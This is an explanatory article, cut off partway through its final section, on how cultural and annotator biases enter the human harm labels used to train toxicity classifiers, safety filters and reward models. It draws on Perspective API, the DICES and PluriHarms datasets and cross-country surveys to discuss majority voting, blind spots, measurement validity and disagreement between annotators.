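# Cultural bias in harm labels: how it enters learned harm functions and how it can be corrected

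## What harm labels and harm functions are

Cultural bias in harm labels is a pattern of error in the human judgements from which AI systems learn what is harmful. A harm label records whether, or how much, one person (an annotator) considers an item harmful. The item may be a text, an image, a chatbot's reply or a software agent's action. Developers train a model on these labels to produce a harm function, which estimates how harmful a new item is. Annotators tend to notice the harms that people where they grew up have learned to notice. When most of them overlook one kind of harm, the harm function learns to treat that kind as safe.

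### From a comment to a decision

A hypothetical company runs comment pages for newspapers in several countries and wants software that removes threats and abuse. Under a story about a woman who has left her husband, a reader writes, "Her brothers will know what to do." In a place where families have attacked or killed women for leaving a marriage, many people would read this as a call for violence, while elsewhere it sounds like a kind remark about a supportive family.

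The company starts with written instructions that tell annotators what counts as harmful, and small choices of wording matter. A real example is Perspective API, a free service that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity required a comment to be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of the discussion. The instructions to annotators required only one of the two. The remark about the brothers contains no rude word, so it would probably fall outside the public definition. Under the annotators' instructions, its label could depend on whether the annotator expected it to make readers leave.

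The company then recruits annotators. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, note that US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, are younger and more often white than the US population. Projects often set no limit on how many items one person may label, so a few annotators can supply much of a dataset. Annotators also rarely get context for the text they label. Other developers have used contractors abroad. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) cites a 2023 Time magazine investigation into Kenyan contractors who earned less than $2 an hour labelling extreme content for an earlier ChatGPT model, and describes a shift since then from basic classification workers towards specialists.

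Suppose five annotators, all from one country, see the remark about the brothers. Four label it harmless. The fifth, who has relatives in a place where such threats are common, labels it harmful. The company wants one label per comment, so it takes a majority vote and records the remark as harmless. Averaging the labels, with harmless as 0 and harmful as 1, would have given 0.2 and shown that the annotators disagreed.

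Training adjusts the model until its outputs roughly match the combined labels on many thousands of comments. When another reader later writes "Her father will sort this out", the model returns a score of 0.06. The company removes comments that score above a threshold, say 0.7, which researchers have often used with Perspective, so this comment stays up. In a chatbot, the same low score would let a reply through, while a high score would trigger a refusal. During training, a low score would mean that the chatbot would not be penalized for writing such a reply.

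Hartmann and colleagues stress that a Perspective score does not match the severity of a comment or the share of annotators who would object to it, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial sample that was half toxic. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that a fall in a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm.

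### Where harm functions are in use

Perspective processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. It worked unevenly across languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of training text caused the gap.

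Social media companies are now handing more of this work to newer models. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside firms for content enforcement and more on AI systems that cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which draws on the Financial Times, language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, and Meta planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some content types by the end of 2026. Meta compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment (*Transforming content enforcement with AI*, 2026). To the extent that those reviewers' judgements set the standard, the system will not be penalised for missing a harm that all of them overlook.

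Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta employees complained to the Guardian that the company's moderation systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because an average across languages can hide poor performance in one of them.

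Safety filters are separate models that screen what users send to a chatbot and what it replies. Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million prompts and responses with safety labels, according to *TRACE* (2026). One label can determine several others, as in the filter from *GLiGuard* (2026). Its developers kept human "safe" and "unsafe" labels unchanged, then had a language model, GPT-4.1, sort the unsafe items into 14 categories of harm. Safe items automatically received the category "benign", so this step would not have caught anything that annotators had wrongly called safe. Better labels help, though the gain can be small. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), replacing the original labels with new human ones raised a filter's F1, a score that combines missed harms and false alarms, from 0.800 to 0.811 on the same prompts.

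Harm functions also shape chatbots during training. A reward model scores replies, and training moves the chatbot towards replies that score well. The harmlessness part of the reward lowers the score of harmful replies. Developers don't have to collect any labels for this. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, takes its rewards from an existing open model instead of one trained on new human labels. The judgements that went into such a model then carry over into products whose developers did not choose the annotators.

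Finally, language models judge harm in place of people. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) studies such judges as a source of training rewards, and one of its prompts casts the model as "a careful content-safety annotator". Results can depend heavily on the judge. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites work in which automated judges overestimated the success rate of attacks on chatbots by a factor of three to four.

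### Random and systematic error

Calling a label wrong requires saying what it should have measured, which is its target. For the comment about the brothers, the target might be harm itself (whether the remark puts the woman in danger), a community's view of harm (whether readers in her town would call it a threat) or the company's policy (whether the remark breaks the written rules). The same label can be right for one target and wrong for another. The target population is the group whose judgements or interests the harm function is meant to reflect. Here it includes the woman's neighbours, although none of them labelled the comment.

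Random error is a departure from the target that averages out over many annotators, such as a misclick or a lapse of attention late in a shift. Systematic error is a departure that many annotators share, so averaging does not remove it. A blind spot is a kind of item that a population regularly labels harmless although it is harmful by the chosen target. Systematic error can also cause harmless items to be marked as harmful. Hartmann and colleagues report that in Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic only because it named an identity.

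Imagine two groups that each label 1,000 comments as harmful or harmless. In the careless group, every annotator gets a random 10% of the comments wrong, independently of the others. In the group with a blind spot, every annotator gets the same 10% wrong and makes no other mistakes. A lone annotator from either group gets about 100 comments wrong. The groups part ways once a majority vote combines several annotators per comment:

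| Annotators per comment | Wrong after the vote, careless group | Wrong after the vote, group with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 28 | 100 |
| 5 | 9 | 100 |
| 11 | fewer than 1 | 100 |

Collecting more labels can correct the careless group's mistakes. A majority vote of three is wrong only when at least two annotators mislabel the same comment, which happens 2.8% of the time. Collecting more labels from the other group costs money but doesn't change the result.

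Developers usually report agreement between annotators as evidence that labels are reliable, but this measure can rate annotators who share a blind spot above careless ones. Two careless annotators agree on 82% of the comments, while two with the same blind spot agree on all of them. In *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three experts labelled 50 trial samples as harmful, potentially harmful or safe, discussed the ambiguous cases until they reached consensus, and later achieved a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as the maximum). Such discussion reduces carelessness and misreadings of the instructions, but it could also lead all three to agree on a mistake. Agreement between language models has the same limitation. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) checked its language-model judge of harmfulness against a model from another family and found a kappa of 0.88, but two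 judges that mostly agree may still miss the same things.

### Sensitivity, false-positive rate and the majority vote

An annotator can miss a harm or raise a false alarm, and a single accuracy figure mixes the two. Statistical methods therefore assume that each item has a true label, an unobserved correct answer (researchers disagree about whether every item has one), and describe an annotator by two rates:

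| | Annotator labels it harmful | Annotator labels it harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly harmful item** | Correct; the probability of this is the sensitivity | Missed harm |
| **Truly harmless item** | False alarm; the probability of this is the false-positive rate | Correct |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 comments are truly harmful. An annotator flags 150 of them, along with 40 of the 800 harmless ones. The annotator's sensitivity is 150/200, or 0.75, and the false-positive rate is 40/800, or 0.05. The annotator labels 91% of all comments correctly but misses a quarter of the harmful ones.

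The annotator's overall sensitivity of 0.75 can average very different rates for different kinds of harmful comment. Suppose 150 of the harmful comments are familiar insults, of which the annotator catches 144, and the other 50 are veiled family threats like the one about the brothers, of which the annotator catches 6. Sensitivity is then 0.96 for the insults and only 0.12 for the threats.

Majority voting misses even more of the veiled threats. If five annotators with these rates judge independently, the majority will flag nearly every familiar insult but only about 1.4% of veiled threats, because at least three of the five must recognise the threat. A single annotator would catch 12%. A company could instead flag a comment whenever at least one annotator objects, which would catch about 47% of the threats but also flag about 23% of the harmless comments.

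The same two rates can describe a finished model. The developer Reflection states in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. This gives a sensitivity of 0.889 and, if every other response to a harmless request counts as a refusal, a false-positive rate of 0.185. Interpreting either figure requires knowing who decided which requests were harmful.

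### Labels as measurements

Social scientists have long measured quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply these methods to fairness in computer systems. They call the unobserved quantity a construct and the procedure that turns it into data its operationalisation. They argue that many unfair outcomes come from a mismatch between the two, which developers overlook because they treat the data as if it were the construct.

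Their simplest example is a person's height. Each measurement equals the true height plus an error, *ĥₙ* = *h* + *εₙ*, and if the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches *h*. Self-reported heights on dating sites behave differently. Both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Collecting further profiles leaves the overstatement in place. A harm label with a shared error *b* has the same form:

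*yₙ* = *h* + *b* + *εₙ*

As the number of annotators grows, the mean approaches *h* + *b*. If we have labels only from that population, we can estimate this sum but not *h* and *b* separately, so we cannot distinguish a harmless item from a harmful one that everybody underrates.

Measurement bias here is a systematic difference between a construct and the observed label that stands in for it. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate its effects with software that selects hospital patients for extra care. The construct was medical need, and the label was the cost of a patient's care. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. In one such model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. More accurate predictions of cost would not have fixed this. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses "bias" in the same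 way and lists the toxicity of online comments among the constructs that a dataset can only approximate.

"Bias" also has an everyday sense, prejudice against a group, and Fleisig and colleagues warn against confusing it with the statistical sense. If a company treats the average label as the truth, the one annotator who recognised the threat about the brothers is statistically biased, because their label is furthest from the average, even though they knew more than the other four.

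Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability, whether similar inputs give similar outputs, from validity, whether the measurements capture what they should. Labels that consistently miss some harms can still be perfectly reliable. A common test of validity is to compare a new measure with an established one, but Jacobs and Wallach caution that this gives false security when nobody has properly validated the established measure. For example, tools that predict reoffending from arrest records will agree with one another even if arrests reflect crime poorly. Agreement from a second team of annotators from the same country gives the same false security, since both teams may miss the same harms.

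Statistics can also partly separate the sources of error in labels. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) split label error into parts due to the item, the annotator and momentary conditions such as tiredness. They tested this on 500 items for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another. Differences between items accounted for more of the variation in errors than differences between annotators or between labelling rounds, and ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label. But Chew and colleagues inferred the correct answers from the annotators' consensus, so a mistake that most annotators shared would have counted as correct. Momentary errors average out, but annotators' own tendencies do so only if they lean in different directions, which is hard to rely on when all the annotators come from one population.

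One proposal is therefore to recruit annotators from several populations, so that one group's labels expose harms that another group misses, and then to correct the errors that remain. A statistical correction uses estimates of each group's sensitivity and false-positive rate, perhaps checked against gold labels from a more trusted source. A causal correction uses a model of why a group mislabels certain items. In the invented case, the company would hire five more annotators from places where families punish women for leaving. If four of them call the remark about the brothers a threat, the company at least knows it has a disagreement to resolve. If all five also call it harmless, the labels give almost no sign of an error.

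## When a difference between annotators is an error

If the newspaper company's second team calls the remark about the brothers a threat, the company cannot tell from the labels alone whether either team made a mistake, or which one did.

The answer depends on the target. Take a chatbot's comic story about a woman who cuts up an old national flag and cleans her toilet with the rags. In an invented survey, 80% of annotators in country A label the story harmful, and 15% in country B do. Assume that both groups represent their countries well. Bias is then the average label minus the target:

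| Target | Value of the target | Bias of A's labels | Bias of B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The view of people in A | 0.80 | 0 | −0.65 |
| The view of people in B | 0.15 | +0.65 | 0 |
| The average of the two countries | 0.475 | +0.325 | −0.325 |
| A company policy that allows jokes about flags | 0 | +0.80 | +0.15 |

The labels are the same in every row, and only the target changes.

### Three roles for annotators

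The target depends on what the developer wants annotators to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training chatbots on people's ratings.)

Under extension, annotators apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. An annotator who disagrees with the developer under extension is wrong by definition, so the developer can overrule the label without losing anything.

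When labels are treated as evidence, annotators inform the developer about something other than the developer's own preferences. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is dangerous, or a community's beliefs. Anthropic's researchers took roughly this approach in 2022, when they mostly let annotators interpret "harmless" as they saw fit.

In the authority model, annotators decide what counts as harmful, much as a small legislature would. Their labels count because of who the annotators are, so there is no independent correct answer that could make a label wrong, although a label must still express a reasonable view of harm. Coyne argues that annotators can have this authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions.

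| Role | Whom to recruit | How to validate the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | The developer's gold labels, or agreement between annotators | Majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between annotators | Majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the share who call the item harmful |
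| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of both. If a company recruits a representative sample of annotators and then removes everyone who disagrees with its gold labels, those who remain represent only the company's views. Vague instructions have a similar effect. OpenAI asked its annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that an annotator could have read this as a question about company policy, community standards or their own opinion.

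The role most relevant to blind spots is providing evidence about facts. For that role, Coyne values a wide range of experience over proportional representation, because outsiders often fail to anticipate how something will hurt people. If 2% of a population has seen family violence of the kind in the example, a proportional sample of 50 annotators will include one such person on average, and that person's label will be lost in a majority vote.

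### Whether a moral disagreement has a right answer

Coyne calls the choice of role "effectively a metaethical question". Metaethics is the study of what moral judgements are about and whether they can be true.

A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, either the flag story is harmful in the morally relevant sense and most annotators in B missed it, or it is harmless and most annotators in A wrongly labeled it harmful. The split indicates a systematic error but doesn't show which group made it. A realist can also accept that effects vary by place. If the story humiliates readers in A and amuses readers in B, each group could be right about its own readers and wrong only when it labels for the other group's readers.

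A relativist holds that calling something "harmful" is true or false only by some standard, such as a culture's, so the majorities in A and B can both be right. An individual annotator can still misapply the local standard, and a developer can be wrong to use B's labels to protect users in A. A relativist can also say that a whole culture fails to recognize a harm, though this is harder. For example, a society that condemns murder but tolerates threats against women who leave their husbands may be violating a standard it already accepts.

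Constructivists think the right answer is whatever people would accept after reasoning in a suitable way, for example with full information and a willingness to justify themselves to everyone affected. Today's labels are therefore provisional. A constructivist would want to know whether most annotators in A would keep their label after talking with annotators in B who see no victim, and whether those in B would keep theirs. Some constructivists expect all careful reasoners to converge. Others think the outcome depends on the values people start with, in which case the two countries might never agree.

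The three positions differ less in the case of the brothers, because whether such a remark signals a real danger to the woman is a question of fact. An annotator who has never heard of such attacks can get the answer wrong under any of the three.

### Why annotators disagree

Two annotators can give different labels for at least five reasons:

| Source of disagreement | Example | A way to check |
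|---|---|---|
| Different values | Both expect the flag story to upset some readers, but one gives more weight to free expression | Give both the same facts and see whether they still differ |
| Different beliefs about consequences | One expects the brothers to attack the woman, the other expects them to help her | Ask what they think will happen |
| Different readings of "harmful" | One includes anything offensive, the other only what could lead to injury | Ask who is harmed and how |
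| Different use of the scale | Both find a remark moderately serious, but one never gives the top rating | Compare their ratings on many shared items |
| No settled view | The same annotator calls a remark harmful on Monday and harmless on Friday | Repeat the item after a delay |

An annotator's false belief about the brothers makes the label wrong if the label is meant to measure harm itself, but not if it is meant to record the view of a community that shares the belief.

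The flag story is adapted from an experiment by Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), reported in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* They presented stories about offensive acts with no obvious victim to 360 adults and children of high and low social status in Brazil and the United States. Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, condemned them as moral violations. Among these participants, emotional reactions to the acts predicted condemnation better than beliefs about harm did.

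Schein and Gray (2018) interpret such judgements differently in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*. They argue that moral condemnation rests on perceived harm, which they describe as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable victim. Perceived harm comes in degrees, and people can see victims where an outside observer sees none. Someone might think the act in the flag story harms the nation, or a child who learns disrespect from it.

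The dispute affects what a label means. If Haidt and his co-authors are right, some annotators who call the flag story harmful mean that it is wrong or disgusting, and a clearer question would change their labels. If Schein and Gray are right, many of them do perceive harm and disagree with others about who can be a victim. A developer could find out which is happening by asking annotators separately whether the story is wrong, whether it hurts anyone and whom it hurts.

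Asking annotators for their reasons costs money, and people often cannot report accurately why they made a decision. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to infer the reasons from labels alone. They used DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each labelled for safety. For every annotator they trained a small model made of readable rules, such as "unsafe if the user says X and the chatbot does Y", and compared its rules with those of a model trained on experts' labels.

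Some annotators labelled a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a misunderstanding, which better instructions or training could fix. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, a case the policy left open. Groups also differed in their priorities. When a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot replied with friendly remarks about nature, millennials were more likely than older annotators to call the reply unsafe.

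These rules show what occurs alongside an unsafe label, but that is not always enough to explain why an annotator chose it. An annotator who flags polite replies to hateful users may have misread the task, or may hold the moral view that politeness condones the hate. Both the mistake and the moral view could produce the same rule.

### Harm to oneself, harm to others and the rating scale

A question such as "How harmful is this?" also doesn't specify whose harm the annotator should consider. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, recruited 637 people to rate 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. Each annotator rated about 50 images from 0 to 4, both on how harmful they found the image themselves and on how harmful they thought others would find it.

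| Group | Harm to self | Harm to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |

Annotators in every group expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. If a single question didn't specify whose harm to rate, this gap could look like a difference between groups. White and Latinx annotators differ by 0.11 when both rate harm to themselves and by 0.16 when both rate harm to others. If the White annotators answered for themselves and the Latinx annotators answered for others, the difference would be 0.50.

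The gap between the two ratings was smaller for women than for men. Wang and colleagues suspected that women were reacting to images that depicted women, so they removed 350 sexual or gender-related images. The result barely changed, which counts against that explanation. The difference between White and other annotators also remained after a similar check with images about race and nationality.

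Annotators' written comments also suggest that they understood harm differently. Some described a distorted face as disturbing or as a sign of pain, although the instructions did not mention image quality. Harm ratings were higher, and agreement between annotators slightly lower, when a language model classified the comments as being about care or purity (a moral concern related to disgust).

Ratings also depend on how people use the scale. One annotator may save a 4 for the worst images while another gives a 4 to anything unsafe. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, separate this habit from what they call responsiveness to severity. They take a reference that marks each item unsafe (*U* = 1) or safe (*U* = 0), and test whether an annotator's scores *S* satisfy:

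P(*U* = 1 | *S* = *s₁*) ≥ P(*U* = 1 | *S* = *s₂*) whenever *s₁* > *s₂*

P(*S* ≥ *s* | *U* = 1) ≥ P(*S* ≥ *s* | *U* = 0)

The upper line requires that a higher score be at least as strong a sign as a lower score that an item is unsafe. The lower line requires that unsafe items reach any given score at least as often as safe ones.

Mishra and colleagues applied these tests to ratings of AI-generated images by groups defined by combinations of ethnicity, age and gender. When trained experts with written guidelines supplied the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the upper test but still separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the others. When the rest of the crowd supplied the reference, Black groups did worst on both tests. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's combined judgement may not capture severity as historically marginalised groups perceive it, while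 the experts' guidelines may cover those groups' concerns better. A low score therefore means that a group's ratings differ from the chosen reference, which is not enough to conclude that the group used the scale badly.

### Checking whether a question works the same way for every group

Psychologists who compare test scores across populations first check for measurement invariance, which means that a question works the same way in each group. For harm labels, it requires that

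P(*Y* = *y* | *θ*, *g*) = P(*Y* = *y* | *θ*)

where *Y* is the answer, *θ* is the severity of the comment and *g* is the annotator's group. Once we know how severe a comment is, knowing the annotator's group should not help us predict the answer. When this fails for a particular question, the question shows differential item functioning.

Suppose two groups label the same comments, and we estimate each comment's severity from several other questions. The groups then answer "yes" at these invented rates:

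| Estimated severity | "Is it threatening?" A | "Is it threatening?" B | "Is it humiliating?" A | "Is it humiliating?" B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Medium | 40% | 40% | 65% | 40% |
| High | 80% | 80% | 95% | 80% |

The groups agree about threats, so a general habit of saying yes cannot explain the gap on humiliation. The word used to translate "humiliating" may have a broader meaning in A's language, or A's annotators may recognise insults that B's annotators miss. The test locates the difference, but finding out which explanation is right requires further investigation.

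Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) built a related model for hate speech in *Constructing Interval Variables via Faceted Rasch Measurement and Multitask Deep Learning*. About 11,000 US workers on Mechanical Turk answered ten questions about comments from a set of 50,000, covering matters such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. In this kind of model, the odds of choosing answer *k* over the next lower answer are

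log [P(*k*) / P(*k* − 1)] = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τₖ*

Here *θ* is how hateful the comment is, *δ* is how hateful a comment must be before people agree with the survey item, *α* is the annotator's reluctance to give high answers, and *τₖ* is the difficulty of step *k* on the answer scale. Estimating *α* lets researchers compare a comment labelled by strict annotators with one labelled by lenient annotators.

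The correction assumes that an annotator's consistent strictness is unrelated to how harmful the comments are. That is reasonable for someone who simply tends to give high ratings, but an annotator who consistently notices real harms that others miss would receive the same adjustment. And if every annotator underrates veiled family threats on all ten questions, the model will give those comments a low *θ*, and differential item functioning will not reveal the problem.

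In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used the same hate speech data and found that annotators tended to rate comments as more hateful when the comments targeted their own racial group. These annotators might be oversensitive, or they might understand the insults better than others. Telling these explanations apart would take outside evidence, for example about what the words mean to the people who use them.

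### Annotators without a settled view

Some labels may not express a stable view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. They looked for similar behaviour in two datasets. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot replies by 1,500 people in 75 countries. *PluriHarms* (2026) contains ratings by 100 annotators of how harmful 150 prompts are, from 0 to 100. Its annotators all lived in the United States and its prompts are in English, so it cannot be used to compare countries.

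Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's scores on pairs of similar items and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In *PluriHarms*, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. For PRISM, they report two rates at the same similarity threshold, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in the main text and 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) in an appendix.

The clearest cases come from PRISM, where some people rated the same exchange more than once. One annotator gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 repeated ratings that differed by 15 points or more and judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot. They chose these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the proportions do not show how common either problem is among all labels.

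The *PluriHarms* figure is harder to interpret because it rests on only seven pairs of prompts. Three pairs made the same request in different words, and an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful, and annotators rated that prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. The 15-point criterion also counts these cases, which make up over 40% of the 240, as inconsistent.

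The best-known results use a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm and computed, for each annotator and theme,

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance of equally many of the annotator's ratings drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Annotators below the median on this ratio rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than those above it, and the correlation between inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable labels tend to be lenient, so averaging will not remove their effect. They also state that filtering out inconsistent annotators shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but that figure is the difference between the two halves. If the halves are equal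 in size, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

They also report that filtering flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To test this, they repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the rating passed 50. Compared with votes drawn from everyone, 17 of the 150 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half voted. Together these make 18.7%, so the published figure seems to add up the effects of two opposite filters. Removing only the inconsistent annotators would flip 11.3% of prompts.

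Could annotators who rate nearly everything high look consistent for that reason alone? Three invented annotators, each rating five prompts about drugs (from mild to severe) and five harmless ones, help to test this:

| Annotator | Drug prompts | Harmless prompts | Mean rating | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates everything high | 88, 92, 90, 88, 92 | 92, 88, 90, 92, 88 | 90 | 1.1 |
| Condemns the whole topic | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 0 |
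| Judges by the details | 10, 10, 10, 90, 90 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 26 | 1.7 |

An annotator who rates everything high would easily pass the 15-point test. But the ratio divides by each annotator's own spread, so this person scores about 1 and does not count as consistent, which answers the simplest version of the objection.

Consistency could still be linked to strictness even if every annotator held a firm view. An annotator who condemns every drug prompt appears perfectly consistent, while one who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones appears worse than random, and the first also has the higher mean. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore come from people who judge by topic. A better test would show annotators the same prompts again after some weeks and check whether those who change their answers are also more lenient. The *PluriHarms* data can't be used for this test because nobody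 rated the same prompt twice.

Annotators can also be consistent and still have a blind spot. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot detect people who interpret a question differently but apply their interpretation consistently. They also leave open whether filtering improves the trained model.

### Disagreement as information

Perspectivists argue that developers should keep disagreement in the data because it carries information. Fleisig and colleagues point out that people differ in what they know about a community and in how much a model's decisions will affect them, and that averaging their labels discards both differences. Majority voting also repeatedly removes the same people's views when they belong to a minority. Oesterling and colleagues found this in DICES, where most demographic groups had rules that flagged some conversations the overall majority had called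 safe. Some perspectivists therefore train models to predict each annotator's or group's labels.

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 for *The Consensus Trap*. They argue that statistical methods that model annotators as noisy sensors wrongly treat differing views as error. Agreement can also mislead, because poorly paid workers who fear losing income may give the answer they think the client wants, which would hide some disagreement before the labels are averaged.

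Still, annotators do make mistakes by their own standards, and diversity of perspectives can't justify a label that its own author finds unconvincing. In the language task that Chew and colleagues analysed, four annotators explained their labels in writing and, two months later, judged the collected labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Sometimes they rejected their own. The estimated rate, from a fitted model, is about 7% for a typical annotator, but it is very uncertain because there were only four.

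The same data also support the perspectivists. Labels on ambiguous items departed from the consensus far more often, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own labels were about a third lower for these items. Much of what looked like error on ambiguous items was an interpretation the annotator still held two months later. The proportions may differ for harm labels.

Developers who want to keep disagreement still have to remove spam and careless work. Fleisig and colleagues recommend including control items that no reasonable person could disagree about, so that a wrong answer reveals inattention. The people who choose these items need to take care, because they can have blind spots too. In the invented case, the first team might have picked the remark about the brothers as an obviously harmless control and dismissed every annotator who recognised the threat.

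## How far harm labels differ between cultures

After hiring its second team, the newspaper company will want to know how many comments the two teams are likely to label differently. Published estimates range from about 3% to 45% of items, partly because researchers asked different questions and counted disagreement in different ways.

### Which harms people rank as worst

*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries, in each country's main language. Each participant read short scenarios, such as a post calling people from a certain country insects, for 33 types of harmful content chosen at random from 66 types drawn from platforms' rules. Participants said what fine the post's author should pay and how much Facebook should spend to remove the post immediately.

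Money has no upper limit, so people could express large differences. US participants rated child exploitation imagery, the worst type, almost 15 times as severe as clickbait, the mildest. On a five-point scale of how upsetting the posts were, the same two types differed by a factor of 1.9.

An open scale also allows absurd answers (one fine was $10¹⁷). Jiang and colleagues capped the highest 5% of answers and rescaled each person's answers to a common range. This removes differences in currency and wealth, along with any tendency to rate everything as harmful. Researchers can therefore use the survey to compare how countries rank harms, but not how strict they are overall.

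No two countries produced the same order. The correlation between two countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. Grouping the 66 types by topic gives these median ranks for five of the countries, where 1 is the most severe:

| Topic | US | Brazil | Egypt | Turkey | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable groups, such as children | 5.5 | 9 | 18.5 | 9 | 18 |
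| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | 27 | 19 | 15 | 42 | 23 |
| Violence | 23 | 27 | 43 | 41 | 40 |
| Sexual content | 32 | 39.5 | 21.5 | 37.5 | 43.5 |
| Regulated goods, such as drugs | 42 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 31.5 | 23 |
| Spam and platform abuse | 59.5 | 59.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 56.5 |

For 18 of the 66 types, the highest and lowest ranks were at least 33 places apart. The widest gap was 45 places, for both sexualised content about minors and depictions of self-injury.

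Some of these gaps are probably noise, because each type received only about 100 ratings per country and neighbouring types were close in severity. In the curve that Jiang and colleagues fitted for India, severity rises by about 1.5% per place, so types ten places apart differ by only 16%. Countries agreed most about the worst and mildest types, partly because a type can hardly rank first or last overall unless most countries rank it there.

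### How strict annotators are in different regions

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) examined whether some populations are stricter overall. In the study, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated English comments on the same scale, from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4. Each person rated 40 comments from a pool of 4,554, and every comment was rated by at least three people in each of eight regions. Half of the comments were likely to divide annotators, so the dataset, D3, contains more hard cases than an ordinary comment page.

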